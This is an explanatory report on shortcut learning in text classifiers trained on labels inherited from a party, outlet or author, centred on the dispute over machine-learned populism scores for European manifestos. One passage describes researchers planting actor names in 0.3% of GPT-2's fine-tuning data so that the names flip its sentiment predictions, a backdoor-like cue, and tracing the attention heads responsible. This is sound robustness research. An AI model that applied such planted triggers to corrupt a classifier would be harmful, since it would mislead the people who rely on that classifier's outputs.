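# Shortcut learning in text classifiers trained on labels inherited from a document, author or outlet

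## What inherited labels are and why classifiers are trained on them

Text classifiers are programs that sort pieces of writing into categories. Political scientists and media researchers use them to measure properties such as populism or partisan slant across far more text than they could read, but they need labelled examples to build one. In *How Populist are Parties?*, Di Cocco and Monechi (2021) took their labels from the PopuList, an expert classification of European parties. They split 268 election manifestos from six European countries into 243,659 sentences, then labelled every sentence from a party on the PopuList's list of populist parties "populist" and gave sentences from other parties the opposite label. A pledge to repair the roads therefore gets the same label as an attack on a corrupt elite if both appear in a populist party's manifesto.

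The road sentence has an inherited label, meaning a label that a text receives because of its source (the party, author, speaker or news outlet it comes from) or the larger document it belongs to. Nobody read the sentence itself and found populism in it. A content label comes from a person or model that has read that particular piece of text and judged it for the target concept, which is whatever the classifier should detect, such as populism, left-right ideology or slanted reporting. Many papers call training on inherited labels "distant supervision". A classifier can reproduce inherited labels perfectly by recognising the source, without detecting the target concept.

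### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier takes in a text and returns a probability for each category. Di Cocco and Monechi used a random forest, an older method that combines the votes of many decision trees. They recorded which words occur in each sentence, ignoring word order, and the trees learned which words go with each label. A random forest has no knowledge of language before this training, so the term fine-tuning does not apply to it.

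Most newer classifiers start from a pretrained language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the method using BERT, a 2018 model with about 100 million adjustable numbers, or weights. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict words that the training procedure has hidden or replaced in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Pretraining needs no labels. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task using labelled examples.

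The program splits the input text into words and fragments of words and turns each into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers of computation then revise each list using all the others, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". A special marker at the front of the text has its own list, which comes to summarise the whole text. These lists are the model's internal representation. A small output layer, added for the task, converts the summary into a probability for each category.

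The training procedure then compares that probability with the label. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, averaged over the N training texts:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text and yᵢ its label. If the model gives "populist" a probability of 0.9 for a sentence with that label, the sentence adds about 0.11 to the sum; if the probability is 0.1, it adds 2.30. For each weight, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many batches of texts. The loss depends only on the label and the probability, so a correct prediction based on the party's name has the same loss as an equally confident one based on an anti-elitist argument.

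Full fine-tuning updates every layer of the pretrained model, so it can reshape the representation around whatever predicts the label. Some studies instead freeze the pretrained model and train only the output layer, which is then limited to the features learned in pretraining. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) does this with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to compare training objectives on equal terms. Results from one set-up may not hold in the other.

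To find out whether a classifier works on texts it has not seen, researchers hold back some of the data for testing. Di Cocco and Monechi used 70% of each country's sentences for training and tuning and the other 30% for the test, so sentences from the same manifesto appeared in both sets. In a random split like this one, the training and test data share sources. In a source-held-out test, every test text comes from a source absent from training. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, built such a test for news by reserving 1,200 articles from 12 outlets and removing everything else those outlets had published from the training data. A classifier that has only learned to recognise outlets can do well on a random split, but that knowledge helps it little with articles from the 12 unfamiliar outlets.

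### Shortcuts and confounders

This kind of failure is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did well on test pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the shapes were moved. Classifying by shape would also have fitted the training pictures, but nothing in them indicated that this was the rule the designers intended.

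Geirhos and colleagues also describe a medical case that is much closer to inherited labels. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well using that hospital's pneumonia rate.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write that neural text classifiers can score highly on benchmarks while relying on surface patterns unrelated to the task. They distinguish patterns that correlate with a label in the data from patterns that the trained model uses. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether models use such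 patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit them out while keeping the relation in meaning between the sentences, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Fine-tuned BERT depended on nine of ten candidate patterns, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a closely related model, on six. On sentiment classification, the same procedure found none that the model exploited. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) define shortcuts in much the same way, as simple, non-robust decision rules that hinder generalisation, for models that work from a few examples in a prompt without fine-tuning.

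In this report, a source cue is any feature that reveals the source, such as a party name, a newsletter notice or a habit of punctuation. A source shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label by recognising the source instead of detecting the target concept. Source cues in a data set make the shortcut possible, but an experiment is needed to show that a particular classifier relies on it.

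In statistical terms, the source is a confounder, a variable that influences both of the things whose relation is under study. Age, for example, raises both the risk of chronic kidney disease and mortality, so it distorts a naive estimate of how much the disease contributes to death. In text classification, the source influences both the words and the label. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, examined clinical notes from the University of Washington Medical Center and from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. Medical students annotated the notes, so these were content labels, yet 41.1% of the Washington notes recorded drug abuse against 19.8% of the MIMIC notes, probably because the sites sampled their notes differently. A classifier trained on the merged collection can gain accuracy by learning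 which site a note comes from, and Ding and colleagues call this confounding by provenance.

With inherited labels, the same dependence is complete. Every sentence in one group of manifestos is labeled "populist" and none in the other is, because the source alone determines the label.

### From party, outlet and author to text

Researchers often give speeches and sentences the label of the speaker's party, articles the label of their outlet, and posts the label of their author. This assumes that what is true of the source is true of each text.

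Labelling texts by party assumes that a party's general character shows in everything published or spoken in its name. A populist party's sentence about road repairs therefore counts as populist, while a mainstream party's sentence against a remote elite counts as non-populist. Di Cocco and Monechi hold that political actors may be more populist in some periods than in others, yet they gave each party the same label for all its manifestos. The label therefore contains no information about within-source variation, the differences in the target concept between texts from one source. When they extended the method to 2,151 sentences from Italian leaders' speeches, they again labelled by party, although leaders and manifestos can diverge. The Spanish Socialists, for example, ranked low in the manifesto scores but clearly higher in a database of leaders' speeches graded by human coders. Di Cocco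 and Monechi suggest the leader's personal style as one possible reason.

Labeling news articles by outlet assumes that every article shares its outlet's political leaning. Baly and colleagues could check this because AllSides, an American platform that rates media bias, labels individual articles as well as outlets. Of 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, 1,080 (3.11%) had a different label from their outlet. The researchers conclude that the assumption generally holds, with many exceptions. The mismatch rate is probably somewhat higher when a dataset includes everything in an outlet's feed. AllSides picks articles to show how different sides cover a political topic, but a full feed also includes sports results and phone reviews, which get labeled "left" or "right" too.

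Labels that posts inherit from their authors describe a trait of a person. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, give the example of a classifier that predicts users' health status from what they write online. If each post takes its user's label, researchers are assuming that the condition leaves a trace in every post, though an ill person also writes about films and the weather. Landeiro and Culotta focus on a second weakness, which is that socioeconomic circumstances affect both health and writing, so a classifier may learn to predict illness from the vocabulary of a social group. When researchers label a politician's posts with the politician's party, they combine this form of inheritance with the first form.

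### Why researchers accept such labels

Labels are still hard to get, although training a classifier has become easy. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a guide for political scientists, Meher (2026) writes that anyone with a laptop and a free weekend can build a working text classifier. But when Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, on 170,623 descriptions of terrorist incidents, it remained unreliable on attack types with fewer than a thousand training examples each. Giving the rarest type about 136 times the weight of the most common did not solve the problem, which Meher attributes to a shortage of data.

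Labelling texts by hand takes time and expertise, and the results can be subjective, as Baly and colleagues note. Di Cocco and Monechi add that a comparative study needs coders for several languages and enough of them to check one another's work, and that the party landscape may have changed by the time they finish. With inherited labels, a single decision about a party covers every sentence it has published. Baly and colleagues report that one collection of hyperpartisan news has 754,000 articles with inherited labels and 1,273 that people annotated by hand.

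Inherited labels also look objective. The list of populist parties is public and backed by experts, and two researchers who apply it to the same manifestos will get identical labels. Ratings of news outlets have similar backing from journalists who follow written guidelines. However, this backing supports only the label on the party or outlet, not the copy of it on each sentence. Researchers also still use some judgement in assigning the labels. Di Cocco and Monechi added one Italian party, Power to the People, to the populist group on their own assessment, and left out of the training data several parties whose status was disputed, including Forward Italy and the Spanish Citizens.

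Cost is a weaker reason to use inherited labels than it was in 2021, because a researcher can now use a general-purpose language model to propose a content label for every text. Meher describes using such a model off the shelf as the option that requires the least technical skill, but notes that the model is not guaranteed to suit the domain.

### The size of the text and the origin of its label

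It is easy to confuse how large the labelled pieces of text are with how they got their labels. A data set of labelled sentences sounds more precise than one of labelled articles, but the sentences may have inherited their labels while someone judged each article individually. All four combinations exist:

| Unit | Inherited label | Content label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Di Cocco and Monechi: manifesto sentences with the party's label | Di Cocco and Monechi: Italian manifesto sentences coded by hand |
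| Article | The 754,000 hyperpartisan-news articles with the outlet's label | Baly and colleagues: 34,737 articles with individual ratings |

Splitting documents into smaller pieces multiplies the examples without adding any judgements. The manifesto collection contains 99 parties, so its 243,659 sentence labels come from at most 99 decisions. Splitting can also turn a content label into an inherited one, as when a coder reads a whole speech and grades it as populist, and a researcher then copies that grade onto each sentence. Baly and colleagues mention an early case from 2006, when Lin and colleagues trained a sentence classifier on labels projected from whole documents.

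Di Cocco and Monechi kept the unit of text the same and changed where the label came from. They hand-coded the Italian manifesto sentences for people-centrism, anti-elitism and a view of society as a struggle between good and evil, then trained a second classifier on these labels. They say their original method estimates the probability that a sentence comes from a typical populist party's manifesto, while a classifier trained on hand-coded sentences estimates the probability that the sentence is populist, whichever party wrote it. The two methods' party scores correlated at 0.88, but the classifiers could still disagree about individual sentences.

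For sentence-level curated data, researchers choose sentences specifically for training, rather than hand-coding whatever a manifesto contains, and give them content labels under written coding rules. The choice of sentences matters because content labels can still correlate with the source. In the AllSides collection, where every article has its own rating, predicting that rating from the outlet's rating alone would be right 96.9% of the time.

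## Why the source is easier to learn than the concept

When labels are inherited, a classifier gets the lowest possible error by guessing who wrote the text. This follows from where the labels come from, so it applies to both random forests and fine-tuned language models.

### The best possible prediction

Let x be a text, s its source and y its label, with y = 1 for "populist". An inherited label is a function of the source, y = g(s), so anyone who knows the party knows the label. The classifier sees only the text, and must average over the sources that might have produced it:

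p(y=1 | x) = Σ p(y=1 | s, x) · p(s | x), summed over all sources s

Because the source fixes the label, the first factor is 1 for every source with g(s) = 1 and 0 for every other source, whatever the text contains. That leaves

p(y=1 | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the sources s with g(s) = 1

Cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the texts that the sources might produce, is lowest when the classifier outputs this probability. The optimal classifier is therefore a source identifier: it estimates the probability that the text comes from each party and adds up the probabilities for the parties on the populist list. The target concept does not appear in the formula. Populist language raises the prediction only to the extent that it is more common in the listed parties' texts, and the same is true of a party name or frequent semicolons.

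### An invented example with two parties

In this example, which uses invented numbers, party A is on the populist list, party B is not, and each supplies 1,000 sentences. Populist language occurs in 15% of A's sentences and 5% of B's. Party A's name occurs in 25% of A's sentences and 1% of B's. Within each party, populist sentences are as likely as other sentences to contain that name.

A perfect detector of populist language would agree with the inherited label on A's 150 populist sentences and B's 950 non-populist ones, or 1,100 of 2,000 (55%). A rule based only on whether the name appears would agree on 250 + 990 = 1,240 (62%). The gap is wider in loss, which is what training minimises. A classifier that always assigns a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.693. Knowing whether a sentence is populist lowers that by 0.014, while knowing whether it contains the name lowers it by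 0.077, about five times as much.

The name rule is a very poor measure of populism. The two parties have 200 populist sentences in total, and on average the name occurs in 38 of them, so the rule finds 19%. It flags 260 sentences, so its precision (the share of flagged sentences that are populist) is about 15%, compared with 10% for sentences picked at random.

The optimal classifier would use both features. The counts below are averages, hence the half sentences:

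| Kind of sentence | From A | From B | Probability of the label "populist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist, contains the name | 37.5 | 0.5 | 98.7% |
| Not populist, contains the name | 212.5 | 9.5 | 95.7% |
| Populist, no name | 112.5 | 49.5 | 69.4% |
| Not populist, no name | 637.5 | 940.5 | 40.4% |

This classifier labels the first three rows "populist" and matches 65% of the inherited labels. Its output still reflects the concept, since it labels all 200 populist sentences correctly, though it also labels 222 others populist. But it ranks sentences wrongly, giving 95.7% to a road-repair pledge that mentions the party and 69.4% to an attack on a corrupt elite that does not mention it.

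Real manifestos contain many source cues. If together these cues always identified the party, the classifier would score 100% on the inherited labels by labelling all of party A's sentences populist, though only 15% of them are. Its predictions would then not depend on whether a particular sentence was populist.

### When inherited labels would be good enough

Particle physicists train classifiers on labels of this kind deliberately. Quarks and gluons both produce jets, or sprays of particles, and nobody can label the individual jets in real collision data. Physicists can, however, collect two samples with different proportions of each. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved that the optimal classifier for telling the two samples apart is also optimal for telling the two kinds of jet apart. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of the wanted class in the two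 samples, with f₁ greater than f₂. Let L(x) be the number of times likelier item x is in the wanted class than in the other class. The corresponding ratio between the samples is

L_M(x) = [f₁ L(x) + 1 − f₁] / [f₂ L(x) + 1 − f₂]

This ratio rises whenever L(x) rises, so both classifiers rank the items the same way. *Multiclass Classification without Labels via Posterior Simplex Geometry* (Bonnet-Guerrini and Petersen, 2026) extends the principle to more than two classes.

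In the two-party example, f₁ is 0.15 and f₂ is 0.05. If populist language were the only difference between the parties, the classifier would give populist sentences a probability of 75% and all others 47%. It would rank the sentences correctly, but neither figure is the probability that a sentence is populist. To choose a cut-off, the researcher would still need a small sample with known proportions, as Metodiev and colleagues point out.

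The proof assumes that each class looks the same in both samples. A's populist sentences would have to be indistinguishable from B's, and likewise for the non-populist ones. Party names, slogans and favoured policies all violate this condition. Much of the disagreement over inherited labels is about how badly real texts violate it, and whether that matters once a researcher averages the scores over a whole party.

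### Predictive features and available features

The formula describes ideal training with unlimited data. What a real network learns also depends on how easily it can extract each feature from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. The researchers generated artificial data with two features, a core feature that matched the class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable but had a larger scale in the input.

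When a shortcut was 85% reliable and 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that availability rises with the correlation between the shortcut and the true label.

Both studies used artificial data or images, so they apply to text only by analogy. Still, a party name is a short string that looks much the same each time, whereas an anti-elitist argument can take many forms and depends on how the words combine. In the two-party example, the name is also the more predictive feature, which is a second reason to expect a network to learn it first.

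For text, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, ran a controlled test with RoBERTa-large, fine-tuning all its weights. The model had to tell which of two English Bible translations a passage came from. Here the translators' style was the target concept, and the shortcut was to recognise the passage itself. Liu and colleagues controlled the strength of the shortcut with an overlap measure:

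α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

C is the identity of the passage and S is the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation, and I(C;S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. α is 0 when each passage occurs in only one translation, so that the passage determines the label, and 1 when both translations cover the same passages, so that the passage gives no information about the label. If C is the source instead of the passage, α is always 0 for inherited labels.

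The model trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data with the same arrangement but only 55.3% on test data at α = 1, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained at α = 1 scored 86.7% on the α = 1 test. Partial overlap in the training data also helped. On the same test, a model trained at α = 0.2 scored 65.4% and one trained at α = 0.6 scored 81.8%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a probe could still identify the passage from the models' internal representations. At the start of training, it could for all of them. By the twentieth pass through the data, the probe could match passages across translations less than 20% of the time for the model trained at α = 1, but more than 80% of the time for the model trained at α = 0. Fine-tuning kept the passage information only when it helped predict the label. The experiment covers one model and one unusual kind of text, but it isolates the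 cause well because only the overlap changed.

### Why more documents do not help

Suppose a researcher has ten thousand sentences from seven political parties, and each sentence inherits its party's label. The researcher effectively has only seven labels. More sentences from the same parties would help the classifier recognise each party, but would add no new evidence about what parties with the same label have in common.

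Any trait that divides the seven parties the same way the labels do fits those labels as well as the intended concept does. If a coin toss decided whether each party had a trait, the trait would have a 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128, chance of matching the labels exactly, so about eight in a thousand such traits would match by accident. Parties on a populist list may also tend to be young, in opposition or hostile to the European Union, which makes a match more likely than chance. Testing on sources held out of training can expose such a match, but testing on a random split cannot.

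In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many domains a learner must sample before its classifier has an acceptably low error on nearly all new ones. A domain is a distribution of labelled examples, which could come from a single source. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of domains needed grows at most in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of decision rules is. The number can be much smaller when the domains are similar.

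Two later papers examine the trade-off between adding sources and adding examples. *Rural Readiness* (2026) describes a method that needs many domains but does not need more labelled examples in total as domains are added. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) finds that the number of examples needed per domain falls as domains are added, down to a fixed minimum. A researcher who already has thousands of sentences per party would therefore probably gain more from another party than from another thousand sentences.

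Adding more parties solves only part of the problem. Dwork and colleagues assume that some single rule has a low error on every domain. A perfect populism detector does not meet that assumption when labels are inherited, because in the two-party example it disagrees with 85% of A's labels and 5% of B's. Adding parties rules out accidental traits such as semicolons, but not traits that the listed parties share. If most of them oppose immigration, a detector of anti-immigration language will keep fitting the labels however many parties the researcher adds.

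### How a cue comes to correlate with a label

Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three causal routes that can make an irrelevant feature predictive. They built artificial versions of each to test invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to suppress such features.

In the first route, the label generates the feature. Grunenwald and colleagues imitated this by inserting a word tied to the class, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". An archive that sorts manifestos by party family and prints the family's name on every page would create such a cue.

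The second is confounding. In the artificial version, a hidden coin toss affected the label and also determined which word the researchers inserted. Confounding is the usual case with inherited labels, where the source, like the coin toss, affects both the label and the words in the text.

Third, selection bias can make a feature correlate with the label even though the two have no causal link, because the way the texts were collected favours cases where they coincide. Grunenwald and colleagues produced this bias by keeping more of the examples in which the feature and label agreed. Di Cocco and Monechi left disputed parties out of their training data, which could have a similar effect. Without the borderline cases, the features that distinguish the clear cases may correlate more strongly with the label.

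The route affects how easily a researcher can remove the cue. Deleting the printed family name would remove the archive's cue, and a different sample could undo selection bias. Under confounding, deleting the party's name leaves every other trace of the party in place.

### What happens inside the network

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, 2025) traced a shortcut through the internal computations of a classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model that reads from left to right, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In a small part of the training data, they replaced actors' names so that a "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. They then tested the classifier on three versions of each of about 10,000 reviews, with the original name, the good actor's name and the bad actor's name.

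The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. Swapping the bad actor's name into positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%, and swapping the good actor's name into negative reviews cut accuracy on them from 69.9% to 33.4%. The average drop was 33 percentage points. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. An imperfect correlation also lowered accuracy, by 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and with the expected label only 80% of the time.

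Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of the model responsible. They ran the model on a review containing the bad actor's name and on the same review with a random name of equal length. They then copied the output of one component from one run into the other and measured how far the model's output shifted from one label toward the other. The largest shifts came from attention heads, which carry information between word positions. One head in a late layer (layer 11, head 2) had the largest effect, followed by two in layer 10.

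The shortcut worked in two steps. Early layers, especially the first, added information about the particular actor at the position of the name. The late heads then used this information to shift the prediction towards one label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the name cannot depend on any later word. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore describe the heads as making a premature decision, before the model has processed the whole review.

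Two experiments tested this explanation. Copying only these components' activations for the bad actor into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the bad actor's name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. Switching the heads off reduced the average accuracy drop caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point.

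These results all concern shortcuts that the researchers had planted or already knew about. They used the heads to develop a method for scoring each word's influence. On unaltered reviews, it picked out numerical ratings such as "4/10", which earlier work had identified as a shortcut. A similar mechanism is plausible for party names in speeches, since they resemble actors' names in reviews. Punctuation habits may work differently because they are spread over the whole text. BERT and similar models read in both directions, so the account of a decision made partway through the text does not directly apply to them.

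### Whether stronger models are more prone to the shortcut

A more capable model should be better both at recognising a populist argument and at telling one party's prose from another's. Experiments with planted cues give some support to both expectations.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests the cue closest to a source. The study used a language model to rewrite reviews and online comments in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, so that style correlated with the label in training, and then reversed the pairing for a second test. All the classifiers were fine-tuned and scored by macro-F1, which combines precision and the share of cases found, averaged over the classes, and runs from 0 to 1. When the pairing was reversed, BERT's score fell by 0.33 on Yelp reviews and 0.45 on comments labelled by emotion. The scores of three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion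 weights fell by 0.05 to 0.13 on the reviews and 0.31 to 0.37 on the comments.

The Llama models were thus more robust than BERT, but the more capable Llama models were not consistently more robust than the others. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and the newer Llama 3 both lost more than the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on both data sets. When the planted cue was the single word "honestly", the 13-billion model fell by 0.56 on the reviews, compared with 0.31 for BERT. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may capture subtle features more easily and so become more susceptible to subtle shortcuts.

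Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar difference between tasks. On an inference test designed so that overlapping words mislead the classifier, fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 74.5% and fine-tuned BERT about 52%. On toxic comments, BERT had the higher accuracy on its worst group, 59.0% against RoBERTa's 55.7%, with groups defined by the label and the demographic identity mentioned. Average accuracy can hide such differences. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that the average accuracy of fine-tuned models rises consistently with size, while accuracy on the worst group follows a very different pattern.

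Results for models that work from a prompt, without fine-tuning, are also mixed:

- *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which larger models picked up an accidental pattern in the examples and got the answers consistently wrong, while smaller models answered almost at random.
- *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) found that robustness generally rose between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, without the sensitivity disappearing.
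- In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), longer reasoning made Claude models worse at predicting grades from data with misleading features, but a few worked examples removed the effect.
- Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed the nouns from 368 new test items. All eight large models they tested kept more of their performance on items written in the style of the MNLI benchmark than on items without its cues.

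*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studies a case closer to inherited labels. Fomin trained simple classifiers to separate malicious requests from harmless ones, using the internal activations of language models that he had not fine-tuned. The texts came from 18 data sets. Most contained only one class, so recognising one of these data sets was enough to predict the label. Recognising the data set was also easy. A classifier using features from an 8-billion-parameter model identified the correct one 96.6% of the time.

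Fomin compared results on data sets used in training with results on data sets absent from it. The area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives, was 16.5 points lower on the unfamiliar data sets for a 2-billion-parameter model and 8.0 points lower for a 27-billion-parameter one. Yet 44% of the larger model's top 50 features depended on particular data sets for their usefulness, compared with 28% for the 8-billion model. Switching off the smaller model's shortcut features barely changed its results, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

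These results are encouraging for larger models, but they come from data in which the label was meant to describe each text, so a model that detected malicious requests perfectly would also have fitted the labels. In the two-party example, the inherited label is wrong for 850 of party A's 1,000 sentences. Getting better at detecting populism therefore soon stops lowering a model's loss, while getting better at recognising party A can keep lowering it until the model identifies the party behind every sentence.

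## Party manifestos: the dispute over machine-learned populism scores

In *When Correlation Is Not Enough* (2023), the political scientists Jankowski and Huber reran Di Cocco and Monechi's method on the same manifestos and concluded that it is unsuitable for deriving populism scores from texts. Both teams used older classifiers: random forests, logistic regression and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Neither team fine-tuned a pretrained language model.

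### From a party list to a score

Di Cocco and Monechi define populists as parties that understand politics as a struggle between the will of the people and a corrupt, conspiring elite. They turn the inherited labels into scores as follows:

1. They copy each party's PopuList status to all its sentences. Depending on the country, this labels 16% to 27% of the sentences populist.
2. They remove punctuation, numbers and common words such as "and", then cut the remaining words down to their stems.
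3. They train a separate random forest for each country on 70% of its sentences, because the manifestos are in different languages.
4. They run each forest on the other 30%. A manifesto's score is the share that the forest classifies as populist, so a manifesto with 20 such sentences out of 100 scores 0.2.

The forest gives each sentence a probability, so the researchers need a cut-off. They chose it with the Youden index, which picks the cut-off that maximises the difference between the share of populist-labelled sentences flagged and the share of other sentences flagged. Jankowski and Huber (2022) note in their appendix that almost no sentence reached a probability above 0.5, so nearly every party would have scored zero with the usual cut-off of 0.5.

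On the test sentences, the area under the curve ranged from 0.77 in Austria to 0.95 in Spain, so the forests separated the two groups of parties fairly well.

### The case for the score

Di Cocco and Monechi's score measures how closely a manifesto resembles those of typical populist parties in the same country. They argue that this resemblance tracks populism well enough to serve as a proxy for it. The method also avoids hand coding, lets researchers update the scores after every election, and gives degrees of populism where the PopuList gives only a yes or no.

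They supported the claim by comparing the scores with surveys in which political scientists rate parties. The scores correlated at 0.81 with the 2017 Chapel Hill Expert Survey's ratings of how important anti-elitism is to each party, and at 0.75 with its item on whether the people or their representatives should decide. Both relationships also held within each group of left-wing, centrist and right-wing parties. The scores correlated at 0.84 with a combined measure of populism from POPPA, a 2018 survey in which 294 experts rated 250 parties.

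The second classifier, trained on hand-coded Italian sentences, was a more direct test of the proxy claim. Its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the original ones, and the researchers concluded from this that inherited labels were good enough where nobody had coded the text.

They then used the scores to track parties over time. The average score rose sharply in Italy. The German Left Party's score also rose steeply, while that of the conservative Austrian People's Party fell.

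### Why agreement with the experts was built in

Jankowski and Huber object that the PopuList is itself an expert classification. A model trained to reproduce it will agree with other experts whenever those experts agree with the PopuList, as POPPA's do. They write the score of party p at election t as

Scoreₚ,ₜ = PopuListₚ + εₚ,ₜ

where PopuListₚ is 1 or 0 and ε is the share of sentences that the classifier gets wrong, counted as negative for a populist party. Since the PopuList value equals the POPPA rating plus a small discrepancy ζₚ, the score is also

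Scoreₚ,ₜ = POPPAₚ + ζₚ + εₚ,ₜ

Training reduces ε, which pulls the score towards the experts' ratings, whatever the text is about. On this view, the high correlations mainly confirm that the PopuList is a good list.

The equation would hold for any score, because ε is defined as the remainder. The error ε is also not always small. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party on the PopuList, scored 0.21, so its error is −0.79. The objection still holds, because a correlation depends on relative scores. Populist parties need only score higher than the others on average, and the training labels teach the classifier to score them that way. The objection does not apply to the parties that Di Cocco and Monechi left out of training, but they included 75 of the 91.

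Under the equation, any change in a party's score over time has to come from the errors, because its PopuList value is the same at every election. Di Cocco and Monechi averaged each party's scores across elections before comparing them with the surveys, which removed this variation from the check.

Jankowski and Huber therefore compared changes in each party's machine-learned score with changes in its rating in V-Party, a data set of expert ratings of parties at each election. Across 84 manifestos from 15 parties, they found no meaningful relationship (coefficient −0.12, standard error 0.37). This is weak evidence on its own, as they acknowledge, because V-Party's experts rated past elections from memory and their ratings change little over time.

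The errors could still be informative if the classifier had learned to detect populist language, but the labels are poorly suited to training it to do that. Jankowski and Huber cite a hand-coded study of European manifestos by Rooduijn and Pauwels, in which only about 15% of even the most populist manifesto was populist. The remaining text, roughly 85% of that manifesto, also carries the populist label.

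### What the classifiers had learned

To see what the forests relied on, Jankowski and Huber ranked the word stems by how much each helped separate the two labels. In Germany the top two were "link", from the Left Party's German name, Die Linke, and "afd". The test set contained 147 Left Party sentences with "link", and the forest classified 143 of them as populist. Those 143 were about a quarter of the Left Party sentences it classified as populist.

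The AfD's score depended on its name even more. The forest classified every sentence containing "afd" as populist, and 71% of the AfD sentences it classified as populist contained the word. The party's score falls from 0.21 to 0.07 when sentences containing the name are excluded. A party could therefore raise its populism score by mentioning itself more often.

The next three German stems meant "public", "social" and "employed". They reflect the make-up of the training data, in which the Left Party supplied 87% of the sentences labelled populist. POPPA's experts rate the AfD as by far the most populist party in Germany, but the forest had mostly learned to recognise left-wing economic policy. Di Cocco and Monechi had themselves warned that the AfD's score was probably too low for this reason.

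In the Netherlands, four of the top five stems were names of non-populist parties, which helped the forest rule out sentences as populist. In Spain, four of the top five were Catalan words, including those for "the" and "with". The only Catalan manifestos in the training data came from In Common We Can, a party labelled populist, so Catalan words were enough to predict the label, and the party scored 0.94. The French and Italian lists were harder to interpret, with stems such as "measure" and "foresee" at the top, although the Italian list included "star", from the name of the Five Star Movement.

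Jankowski and Huber tried to repair the gradient boosting model by removing seven party names from its 8,342 German stems. The F1 score fell only from 0.485 to 0.449, so many other cues remained. Stems for "employed", "social" and "market economy" gained importance. The ten sentences with the highest probabilities all came from the Left Party and dealt with matters such as unemployment benefits, hospital ownership and minimum pensions. The AfD now scored barely above the mainstream parties.

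The Dutch result was less clear-cut. After the researchers removed ten names, the model still separated populist from non-populist parties, and all ten of its top passages came from the left-wing Socialist Party, including a table of contents. The highest-ranked passage, however, attacked the European Union as an undemocratic project that strengthens big business at the expense of popular control, which comes closer to anti-elitism than anything in the German list. Jankowski and Huber see no clear sign that the model had identified populism, and attribute the ranking largely to left-wing ideology.

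Using single sentences as the unit of analysis was not enough to prevent the shortcut, because a sentence can still contain a party name or a Catalan article. Unit length did affect the scores, however. Di Cocco and Monechi's data accidentally included the Left Party's 2005 manifesto twice, once divided into sentences and once into longer paragraphs. The sentence version received a high populism score and the paragraph version a very low one. Jankowski and Huber conclude that the data do not show the Left Party becoming more populist over time.

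### Austria's mislabelled manifestos

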